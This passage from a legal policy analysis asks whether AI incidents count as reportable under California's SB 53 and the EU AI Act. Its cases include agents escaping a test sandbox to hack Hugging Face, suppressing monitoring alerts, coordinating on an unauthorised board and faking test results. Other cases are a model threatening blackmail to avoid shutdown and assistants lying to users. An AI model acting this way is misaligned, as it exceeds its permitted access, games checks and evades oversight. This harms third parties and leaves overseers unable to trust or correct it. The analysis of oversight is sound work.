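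| A model deceives a user but not its developer | No | Only if someone is hurt | No | The developer was not deceived |

In the flattery case, a man believes that his neighbours are poisoning him. A chatbot agrees with him for weeks, and he attacks one of them. The committee knew about the general problem, since its analysis mentions chatbots that keep people engaged through flattery. But this chatbot gave no help with a weapon and never resisted its developer, and far fewer than 50 people were injured. Someone could argue that the developer had lost control, in the broad sense, of a system that was pursuing approval at the user's expense. The developer would answer that it could have corrected or withdrawn the chatbot at any time, and would probably win.

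In the staged test, researchers give a model access to a fictional executive's email and tell it that he plans to shut it down. The model threatens to reveal his affair. Nobody is harmed, and an open threat is not a deceptive technique. If the model also lied to the researchers to avoid the shutdown, the exclusion for evaluations would apply. The law might not require a report even if the model threatened a real executive at a customer's company. Extortion is on the list of crimes in the definition of catastrophic risk, but it counts only if it leads to harm on a very large scale.

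The agent that fakes test results is writing payment software for a bank. When it can't get the program to work, it invents a set of passing results. This deceives the bank, which is not the developer. If the agent did the same to engineers at the company that trained it, the deception would be against the developer, as the law requires, and the outcome would depend on what the tests were for. Faking the results of a safety check could well subvert the developer's controls, though the question of catastrophic risk would remain. Faking the results for an ordinary feature probably wouldn't subvert them.

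The disabled logging is the only case that might be reportable without an injury. A developer's engineers ask an internal model to speed up a slow computing job, and it switches off the system that records its actions. If it includes this in its summary of the work, it has weakened the monitoring without deceiving anyone. If it writes false entries to fill the gap, it has met every condition except perhaps the one about catastrophic risk. A developer might reasonably decide not to report the incident if the model had no internet access and had done poorly in tests of hacking. That decision would be much harder to justify for a model that could carry out cyberattacks unaided, because the missing records might have shown an attack.

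In the last case, an assistant that manages a patient's medicines changes her schedule against her instructions and tells her it changed nothing. The developer's logs record everything accurately, so the deception clause doesn't apply, however serious the lie. If the patient becomes ill as a result, the loss-of-control clause might apply, because it doesn't specify whose control must be lost, and the definition of catastrophic risk mentions the control of the "developer or user". The developer would then have to report the illness, though it had no duty to report the lie that led to it.

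## The 2026 agent break-ins as a test of the law

Six months after SB 53 took effect, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. OpenAI may have had no duty to report the attack to Cal OES, although most people would probably expect an incident reporting law to cover it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents in the test ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Researchers had turned off the filters that block high-risk hacking in OpenAI's public products and had confined the agents to a computing environment without internet access. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently without any human telling them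 to.

The attack lasted about two and a half days, from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Hugging Face noticed it first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and announced this the next day. In early August, 15 state attorneys general claimed in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew its own technology was involved, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*.

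METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI systems, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. Arnold and Llerena had written in July that the agents were after the answers to the test, but METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how it was scored. On either account, the agents attacked a company unconnected to the test in order to do better on it.

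### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, published an analysis in the same month as the attack, concluding that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Their conclusion extends beyond California because New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in identical terms.

Three of the four clauses do not apply because they require harm that did not occur. No one died or was injured, and Hugging Face's losses were far below a billion dollars. SB 53's loss-of-control clause applies only if someone is hurt, so it would not cover the break-ins even if everyone agreed that OpenAI had lost control of its agents, and not everyone did. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function in a system doing a task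 it had been given, according to Common Dreams, a news site.

Arnold and Llerena therefore concentrate on the deception clause, which they divide into three elements.

Arnold and Llerena first consider whether the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. The agents tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen information after getting around its restrictions, which looks like deception. But they may have just been using every means available to solve the task, and when Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's later finding about the scoring makes deception somewhat more plausible, because an agent that studies the scoring to earn marks without doing the work is trying to give its developer a false picture of its abilities. Still, this is much less clearly deceptive than falsifying a log, and a court might not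 accept it as deception.

The next element is whether the behaviour happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think this is arguably met. The test was meant to measure hacking ability on set tasks in a controlled environment, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, its designers had not planned for an attack on a real company. California's Attorney General has since argued that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", but that wouldn't change the answer, because OpenAI could have foreseen that its agents might escape without having designed the test to make them do it.

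Arnold and Llerena think the final element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. They grant that autonomous hacking worsens the possible consequences of a model's actions, but point out that most improvements in AI models do the same. Because the attack caused limited financial loss and no injuries, they consider it far from the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage described in the law.

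This last argument is weaker than the others. The deception clause requires that the model's behaviour demonstrate an increased *risk*, and a small loss can demonstrate a large risk. Agents that can break into a technology company without human direction might do the same to a hospital. SB 53's list of routes to catastrophe includes carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading a developer's control, and the agents did both. OpenAI called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said it was sharing its findings partly to help people judge what models could now do. If the attack changed OpenAI's own estimate of its models' abilities, it is difficult to argue that it demonstrated no increase in risk. OpenAI could still reply that the increase was not material, or that it already knew its models had these abilities.

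Arnold and Llerena's more general criticism is that a developer has to satisfy every condition at once, and often can't tell without further information whether an incident involved deception or increased the risk to the public. Incident reports are supposed to supply that information.

The July 2025 text of SB 53 would probably have required a report whether or not an agent had lied. That version made loss of control reportable if it damaged rights in money or property, and Hugging Face presumably spent money on its response.

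### What later evidence adds about concealment

Evidence of concealment would settle the first element in favour of reporting. Several pieces have appeared since July, but they vary in quality.

METR's finding about the message board is the best of them. The agents communicated through a channel that OpenAI had not approved, which suggests that they got around at least one of its controls. But the finding doesn't establish that they chose the board because OpenAI's staff would not see it, which would be much closer to a deceptive technique than using a convenient channel without permission.

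The attorneys general's letter, citing Reuters, makes the more alarming claim that an agent had left notes telling future versions how to "free themselves from OpenAI's internal constraints", as quoted in The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. If this is accurate, the agent was trying to help future versions subvert OpenAI's controls. But the notes could have been visible to anyone who looked, and the attorneys general were relying on press reports rather than OpenAI's records.

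Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California accuses OpenAI of developing models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". Such deception would fit the clause well, but the allegation concerns OpenAI's models in general, and the state would have to connect it to a particular event before that event became reportable. The monitors may themselves be AI systems. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely primarily on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A model that fools an automated monitor has arguably deceived the developer that installed it, but no court has ruled on this.

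The later evidence therefore makes it more likely that the agents subverted OpenAI's controls, and leaves deception plausible but unproven.

OpenAI's weak monitoring complicates the matter further. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the company admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. A developer that monitors its models carefully is more likely to see them falsify records or hide their actions, and so to acquire a duty to report, than one that does not. OpenAI's agents may also have had no reason to hide from monitors that were not watching them, in which case nothing reportable happened.

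The reporting deadline is also unclear. If OpenAI discovered a critical safety incident on 20 July, it had until 4 August to report it, but METR did not publish its findings until 26 August. SB 53 does not specify whether the deadline changes when a company learns of an event in July and finds out in August that the event involved deception. The sensible interpretation is that a new 15-day period begins, since the company could not have discovered a *critical safety incident* before it knew the facts that made it one. But a company could exploit that interpretation by investigating slowly.

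### Other cases from 2026

Other developers besides OpenAI have had this problem. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). NPR reported that Meta has also said its systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

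The three break-ins by Anthropic's models probably weren't reportable. No injury appears in the public accounts, so only the deception clause could apply. If a mistake by Anthropic gave the models access to the outside world, they may not have had to subvert any control. The case would be different if the models had realised that their targets were real and then misreported what they had done. If the earliest break-ins went unnoticed from April to July, the 15-day deadline would not have started until July.

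California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. Under SB 53, this is no easier to report than the attack on Hugging Face, though the people whose records were in those databases might think it worse. A loss of medical privacy is neither bodily injury nor, in any ordinary sense, property damage, and an agent that tricks a foreign health service has not deceived its own developer.

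The state also alleges that groups of experimental agents compromised OpenAI's internal systems and obtained administrator-level access to critical ones. Any deception the agents used would have been against the developer, as the law requires. Administrator access is also worrying because someone who has it can often change permissions and delete records. This incident is a better candidate for a mandatory report than the Hugging Face attack, although it did no damage to any outsider. Whether a report was required would depend largely on whether the agents disguised what they were doing.

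The closest fit to the deception clause is probably something OpenAI described in October 2026. According to the Associated Press, which was summarising the complaint, OpenAI reported that it had discovered that agents deployed inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A comparison with the clause goes roughly as follows:

- **Deceptive techniques.** Suppressing an alert keeps the people who rely on it from learning that something has happened, which is closer to deception than simply breaking a rule.
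- **Against the developer.** The agents were working inside OpenAI, and the alerts were OpenAI's.
- **To subvert monitoring.** This is a plain description of what suppressing an alert does, if the agent's purpose was to escape notice and not, for example, to silence a faulty alarm.
- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** The agents were apparently in use within the company, so this condition is probably met unless testers provoked the behaviour.
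- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This would depend on what the agents could do once nobody was watching, including whether they could reach the internet or alter other systems.

The phrase "were able to" leaves unclear whether the agents actually suppressed alerts during their work, though OpenAI would know. If they did, OpenAI had a strong reason to report to Cal OES. If its engineers found only that agents could do so, they had found a hazard, but the clause covers only a model that "uses" deceptive techniques.

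Sometimes only a third party, rather than the developer or a victim, notices the behaviour. The Vanguard USA (2026) reported that the AI company Cohere had seen Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model try to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. SB 53 did not require Cohere to report this because Cohere had not trained the model. Cohere could have sent a voluntary report, but Cal OES could have left it unread.

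### Whether any developer filed a report

It remains unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta filed a critical safety incident report about any of these events. SB 53 makes it hard for outsiders to find out, because incident reports to Cal OES are exempt from public records requests and the first annual summary, due in 2027, will not name companies. The law allows a company to announce that it has filed but gives it little reason to, since an announcement might look like an admission that the event had increased the risk of a catastrophe.

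Two public statements offer indirect clues about whether OpenAI reported the incident to California under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta said in September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarised Politico's reporting. That could mean OpenAI had contacted the state, or only that the office had followed the news. OpenAI also promised to share its technical report with "relevant government authorities", as The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reported, but a company can share a report voluntarily without conceding that SB 53 requires it.

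The lawsuit provides a slightly better clue, because in it the state complains that OpenAI has refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. SB 53 allows Cal OES to pass incident reports to appropriate state agencies, so if OpenAI had reported every incident, the Attorney General could presumably have asked Cal OES for the reports. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have reported most of them. This doesn't show that it broke the law, because most of the incidents may not have been reportable.

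The state might not have learned much from a report, because the law requires little information and OpenAI's public announcement of 21 July had already covered most of it.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September. At the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena for information, which his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court.

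The state makes two main claims. The first is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, which in California law means roughly something that harms or endangers a considerable number of people at once. Bonta argues that the company's testing puts anyone with an internet-connected computer at risk, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from unsafe experiments. The second is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI told customers and the public that it tested its models under strict control, even though it had ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents were escaping and misusing other organisations' resources. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, the Associated Press reported.

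The complaint's caption lists the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute as the laws the suit relies on, but not SB 53. In the introduction, the state accuses OpenAI of poor safeguards, misleading statements and obstruction, but not of failing to file an incident report. The state therefore does not appear to be seeking SB 53's own penalty. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

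The state may have chosen these claims because it can argue that OpenAI endangered the public without proving that the attack was a critical safety incident or that an agent deceived anyone. Another possible reason is that a court can order a company to stop creating a nuisance, which could cost OpenAI more than a $1 million fine. The state may also have had grounds under SB 53 unrelated to incident reports. It alleges in its complaint that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, which could violate SB 53 if those policies were part of its published framework. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported in September that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including some on loss of control.

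#### The 80 incidents

OpenAI allegedly told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR noted that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

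The 80 events may not all have been attacks like the one on Hugging Face, because "lost control" could also describe an agent that ignored an instruction to stop but never left OpenAI's computers. The wording is the state's, and OpenAI may have used a different definition when it counted. Without a description of each event, nobody outside the company can tell how many were serious.

Even on the state's reading, SB 53 might not have required companies to report any of the break-ins. The public accounts mention no deaths or injuries, and the loss-of-control clause applies only if someone is hurt, however many times a company loses control of its agents in testing.

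#### The subpoenas and OpenAI's reply

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It alleges the company answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications that described selected incidents in general terms. OpenAI has not answered the state's "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

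OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had also found. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He added that it would continue to cooperate with the Attorney General. No court has yet tested the state's allegations.

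Pusateri has a point about other companies, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins too. That is a weak defence to a claim that OpenAI's testing was unsafe, but it matters for reporting. According to NPR, California used OpenAI's own disclosures to make its case. Other developers will have noticed this. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that, while reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. If reports were mandatory and the state kept them confidential, cautious and candid companies would at least be in the same position.

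### How the state found out

California learned about these events mainly from Hugging Face, OpenAI's public statements, outside researchers and its own subpoenas. There is no public sign that the Cal OES portal contributed anything. In November, the Attorney General's office asked the public to send it more information through its own online form.

This partly worked. The public knew of the Hugging Face attack within days, and the Attorney General had sued within about four months. But each source of information had limits. Hugging Face is a technology company that could detect an intrusion and trace what the intruder did. If agents were misusing other organisations' resources in the weeks before, as the state alleges, some of those organisations may not have noticed, or may not have known whom to blame. The fifteen attorneys general who wrote to Altman cited news articles for much of what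 they knew, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). Subpoenas can compel a company to produce documents, but officials usually need to know what happened before they can ask the right questions, and in this case the answers contained little detail.

California also had influence over OpenAI that it may not have over other developers. According to the Shopifreaks summary, Bonta had approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review the safety of each model.

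Victims can report only incidents that affect them. Hugging Face could disclose an attack on its own servers, but no customer or outside company would have seen an agent suppress an alert inside OpenAI. The state knows about that episode because OpenAI chose to describe it.

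## Europe's three reporting forms and what they accept

People who use one of the European AI Office's three forms have to allege that somebody has broken the AI Act, whereas people who use California's portal describe an event. The two systems therefore collect different information, because a model can do something alarming without its maker breaking any rule, and a company can break a rule without anything going wrong. The Act also requires companies to report certain events, but only if they make the most powerful models, and they do not use these forms to do so.

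### The whistleblower tool

The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a company it supervises. The Commission's guidance includes former employees and self-employed collaborators in this group, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds suppliers and says people working outside the EU can also use the tool. AIWI supports whistleblowers at AI companies and gave the office some advice on the tool's policies.

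Whistleblowers may stay anonymous and write in any official EU language. Three staff members receive all the reports, according to AIWI, and need the sender's consent to share identifying information with third parties.

Pingen lists the time limits the office has committed to. It confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, it tells the whistleblower what it has done about the report, though it does not promise to finish an investigation by then. Members of the public who report to Cal OES have no right to any of these responses.

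Latvijas Banka says the tool covers breaches of the Act's rules on prohibited practices, transparency, high-risk systems and general-purpose models. In its launch invitation, which AIWI quotes, the Commission also asked for information about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". Under that wording, an engineer who found that a model was deceiving its testers could write to the office without first working out which article the company had broken. The Commission now describes the tool as being for "harmful practices or other violations", which could be read more narrowly.

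### The complaint tool

Anyone can use the complaint tool, under their own name. It is based on Article 85 of the Act, which lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority, a public body that checks whether products on sale comply with the law. Complainants do not seem to need special standing or proof of damage, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Decoded*.

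The form asks for the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description of the alleged infringement. The complainant receives a reference number, and the office tells them if the complaint falls outside its remit. If the complainant agrees, the office may pass the complaint to a national authority. The European Commission gives no time limits for any of these steps. *Article 85*, reproduced from the 2024 text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires authorities to take complaints into account in their surveillance work but does not require them to investigate each one.

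The tool covers AI systems, which are the products people use, but not the models inside them. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on OpenAI's models. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, rewrote the rules on which systems the AI Office supervises. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the office supervises systems whose maker, or a company in the same corporate group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, such as YouTube or Google Search. Exceptions include systems used in critical infrastructure.

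A complaint about ChatGPT should therefore go to the AI Office, but a complaint about a bank's chatbot should go to a national authority, even if the chatbot runs on the same OpenAI model. Most users would not know which model a bank had bought, but they could identify the bank.

### The form for companies that build on someone else's model

The bank in that example is a "downstream provider", the Act's term for a company whose AI system contains a general-purpose model. Article 89(2) gives such companies a right to complain to the Commission about the model's maker. The company emails a signed form that explains why it qualifies and gives the reasons for its complaint, and attaches any evidence it has. As with the complaint tool, the company gets a reference number but no timetable.

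Of the two complaint forms, only this one accepts complaints about Articles 53 to 55. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to downstream providers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Article 55 applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, has systemic risk. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

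A company may hesitate to use the form against its own supplier. According to PPC Land's summary of the Commission's privacy statement, officials keep personal data for ten years after closing the file, and the company complained about can consult the file in its own defence. A start-up whose product depends on a single model would be accusing the firm that could cut off its access to that model. PPC Land expects this to limit how often companies use the form.

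Complaints about AI systems raise a similar problem. In November 2026, Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* asked the Commission to better protect third parties who give it information in those cases. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

### Who can complain about a model

The complaint tool does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55, so a member of the public with no work connection to the provider and no product built on its model has no form for them. Article 55 contains most of what the Act requires companies to do about dangerous behaviour by a model. The restriction comes from the Act itself, since Article 89(2) grants its right of complaint only to downstream providers.

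A national authority can do little to fill the gap. Article 85 is worded to cover complaints about an infringement of any provision of the Act, and *Obligations regarding other AI systems*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, repeats that wording without excluding general-purpose models. But the AI Office supervises the providers of those models, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains, so a national authority could not rule on a complaint about one. Under Article 88, the authority may ask the Commission to use its powers if the authority needs the Commission's help for its own work, but the complainant can't make it ask.

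The Act's scientific panel is a better fit in substance. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then use its investigative powers. An alert doesn't require an infringement or harm, so it could cover a model caught deceiving its developer. Only the panel can send an alert. It has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. A member of the public could write to one of them, but the expert would have no duty to reply.

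The remaining option is to report to the company. The Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for providers of general-purpose models. Companies that sign its safety chapter must give users and other third parties a clear way to report incidents, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must also look for incidents in press reports, research papers and incident databases, so a careful published account of what a model did may oblige its maker to consider whether the event is reportable. However, the company hears the allegation first and decides whether to report it to the regulator.

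Anyone can also write to the AI Office, but a letter sent outside the three channels gets no reference number, and there is no published procedure for handling it.

### What the Act calls a serious incident

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, they must also tell national authorities. Article 3(49) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

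- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition is broader than California's in some ways. It has no threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and it covers indirect harm. Serious damage to one hospital's computers could qualify. So could an AI agent's theft of private medical records, because EU data protection law protects a fundamental right. Either event could count even if the company had not lost control of the model.

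The EU definition of a serious incident is narrower than California's in the respect that matters most for misalignment, because it leaves out near misses. An agent that falsifies its developer's logs and is caught before it does anything else has not caused a serious incident, though California's deception clause might cover it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of the two laws by Gomez and others, who found that neither has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, or to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible.

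The wording also fits models awkwardly. Article 3(49) covers malfunctions of an AI *system*, but Article 55 imposes the duty on the provider of a *model*. If a bank's own software caused a model to misbehave and a customer was ruined, the bank and the model's maker might each think the other should report it. An agent that breaks into a computer because it is skilled at hacking has arguably not malfunctioned, although the definition also includes the word "incident" without explaining it.

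Article 73 separately requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, to report serious incidents. The Omnibus postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The reporting duty presumably cannot take effect before the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Until then, reports under the Act will come mainly from the makers of the largest models.

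### The Code of Practice's deadlines

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* replaces the vague phrase "without undue delay" with specific numbers of days. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its safety and security chapter as independent experts. Signatories promise to send a first report within a deadline that depends on what their model's involvement led to. The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, or that a link is reasonably likely.

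| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights to the outside, by thieves or by the model itself | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

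If the incident continues, the company sends an update at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it, the root cause and any corrective action, which is far more than the four items California asks for. The final report should also mention any related patterns the company has noticed since release, such as near misses, so the AI Office may learn about these after a more serious incident.

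Under the second row of the table, a company must report a model that copies its own weights if the copying amounts to a serious breach, even if nobody was hurt. California's weights clause would require an injury. The Code probably goes further than the Act here, because Article 3(49) does not list cybersecurity breaches. Stolen weights might count as serious harm to property, but a model that copies itself to a rented server has not obviously deprived anyone of anything.

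The Code makes loss of control one of four risks that every signatory must assess, but the chapter does not list it among the outcomes that require an incident report. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the sources it mentions include deception and resistance to having goals changed. If an agent ignores an instruction to stop, and an engineer stops it by cutting the power, the event belongs in the company's risk assessment, but the company doesn't have to report it to the AI Office. If the same agent had first attacked another company's servers, the five-day reporting deadline would apply.

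Signing the Code is optional. Providers can show that they comply in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign, according to PPC Land. It must still report serious incidents under Article 55, but it has not promised to treat self-copying as one of them.

### How the rules worked in 2026

OpenAI filed an incident report with the AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published in September 2026. According to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*, Commission officials said on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their break-ins before announcing them. It is unclear whether Anthropic's message was a formal report under Article 55.

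Lawyers and consultants disagree about whether OpenAI had to file the report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) doubts that the Act required the report. The Code's five-day deadline for cyberattacks suggests a duty to report, at least for a signatory such as OpenAI. It's less clear whether the list in Article 3(49) covers the intrusion, because it's uncertain whether it did serious harm to Hugging Face's property or breached anybody's rights.

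Another objection would apply however much harm the agents had done. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters that this puts the tests beyond the Act's reach (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The argument is stronger for the unreleased model in the OpenAI test than for GPT-5.6 Sol. The exemption also does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", though OpenAI would reply that it had intended its test to stay inside a closed environment. No court has decided whether the exemption still applies once an agent escapes from a laboratory.

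The AI Office did not receive a report about two other episodes, which outside researchers made public. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German collaborative site for software developers, to store results and leave clues for later agents. In some cases they also tried to get around their own restrictions. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). In the other episode, researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May and had looked for ways to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit.

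Euractiv concluded that OpenAI seems to interpret the duty to report narrowly, since it reported only the gravest of the three. That interpretation may well be correct. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, argues that the events on the German site fell short of a serious incident. They do not seem to satisfy any item on the list. Yet a regulator worried about loss of control would want to know about agents that leave one another notes on a stranger's website and test the limits of their own restrictions.

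The researchers who discovered this could not have used a European form to complain that OpenAI had neglected its Article 55 duties unless they had a work connection to the company or a product built on its models. They published their findings online instead. This worked in that the Commission was soon answering journalists' questions about them, but it depended on the researchers being willing to work in public and able to get attention.

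### One discovery, two reporters

Suppose a university researcher is testing an AI company's email assistant. She tells it not to contact her colleagues, and it writes to one of them anyway. Then it deletes the message from her "sent" folder and tells her it contacted nobody. She repeats the experiment 50 times and gets the same result 12 times.

As an outsider, she can use the complaint tool because the company made both the assistant and the model inside it, but she may struggle to find an infringement that the tool covers. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but the assistant never pretended to be human. Article 5 bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if these distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A few unwanted emails probably don't meet that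 test. She would most like to accuse the company of failing to assess and reduce the risk of a model escaping human control, but that accusation falls under Article 55, which the tool doesn't cover.

With the same evidence, she could use a different form if her circumstances were slightly different. If the company had hired her as a contractor to test the assistant, that professional connection would let her use the whistleblower tool. If she had released her own app using the company's model, even for free, she could argue that she was a downstream provider and complain about Article 55 directly.

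A year later the company hires her, and she finds in its internal records that the assistant has hidden its actions from thousands of users and that managers left this out of the risk assessment. She can now use the whistleblower tool to report anonymously to the AI Office that the company breached Article 55 by failing to assess and reduce a systemic risk. This allegation has a firm basis because, according to Help Net Security, the Commission has confirmed that providers of the most advanced models must address loss of control and harmful manipulation. She should probably not allege that the company failed to report a serious incident unless the hidden messages led to one of the listed harms, because the company could plausibly argue that deleted emails are not a serious incident.

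### Protection against retaliation

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which member states implement through national law, forbids employers to dismiss, demote, blacklist or otherwise punish people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to reports of infringements of the Act, but only from 2 August 2026, according to a Commission statement quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. For the tool's first eight months, insiders relied mainly on confidentiality for protection. AIWI argued that some were already protected because other EU laws, such as those on product safety, might apply to the same facts.

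The employee needs reasonable grounds to believe, when she reports, that the information is true and concerns a breach. The Directive protects her even if she turns out to be wrong, or if she reports anonymously and her employer later identifies her.

An engineer might have no protection if she used the tool to report something dangerous but lawful, such as a model deceiving its testers when the company had responded exactly as the law requires. The office invited information about activities that could endanger public trust, but the Directive protects reports of breaches, which it defines as acts that are unlawful or defeat the purpose of the rules. She would do better to explain which duty she thinks the company has neglected, though the tool may not require it.

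The larger limit is that the Directive, according to AIWI, protects only people whose contracts are governed by EU law, while most people who build frontier models work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco can report to Brussels, and may value an inbox run by people who understand AI, but she would have to rely on anonymity or American law for protection from her employer.

### What the AI Office can do with a report

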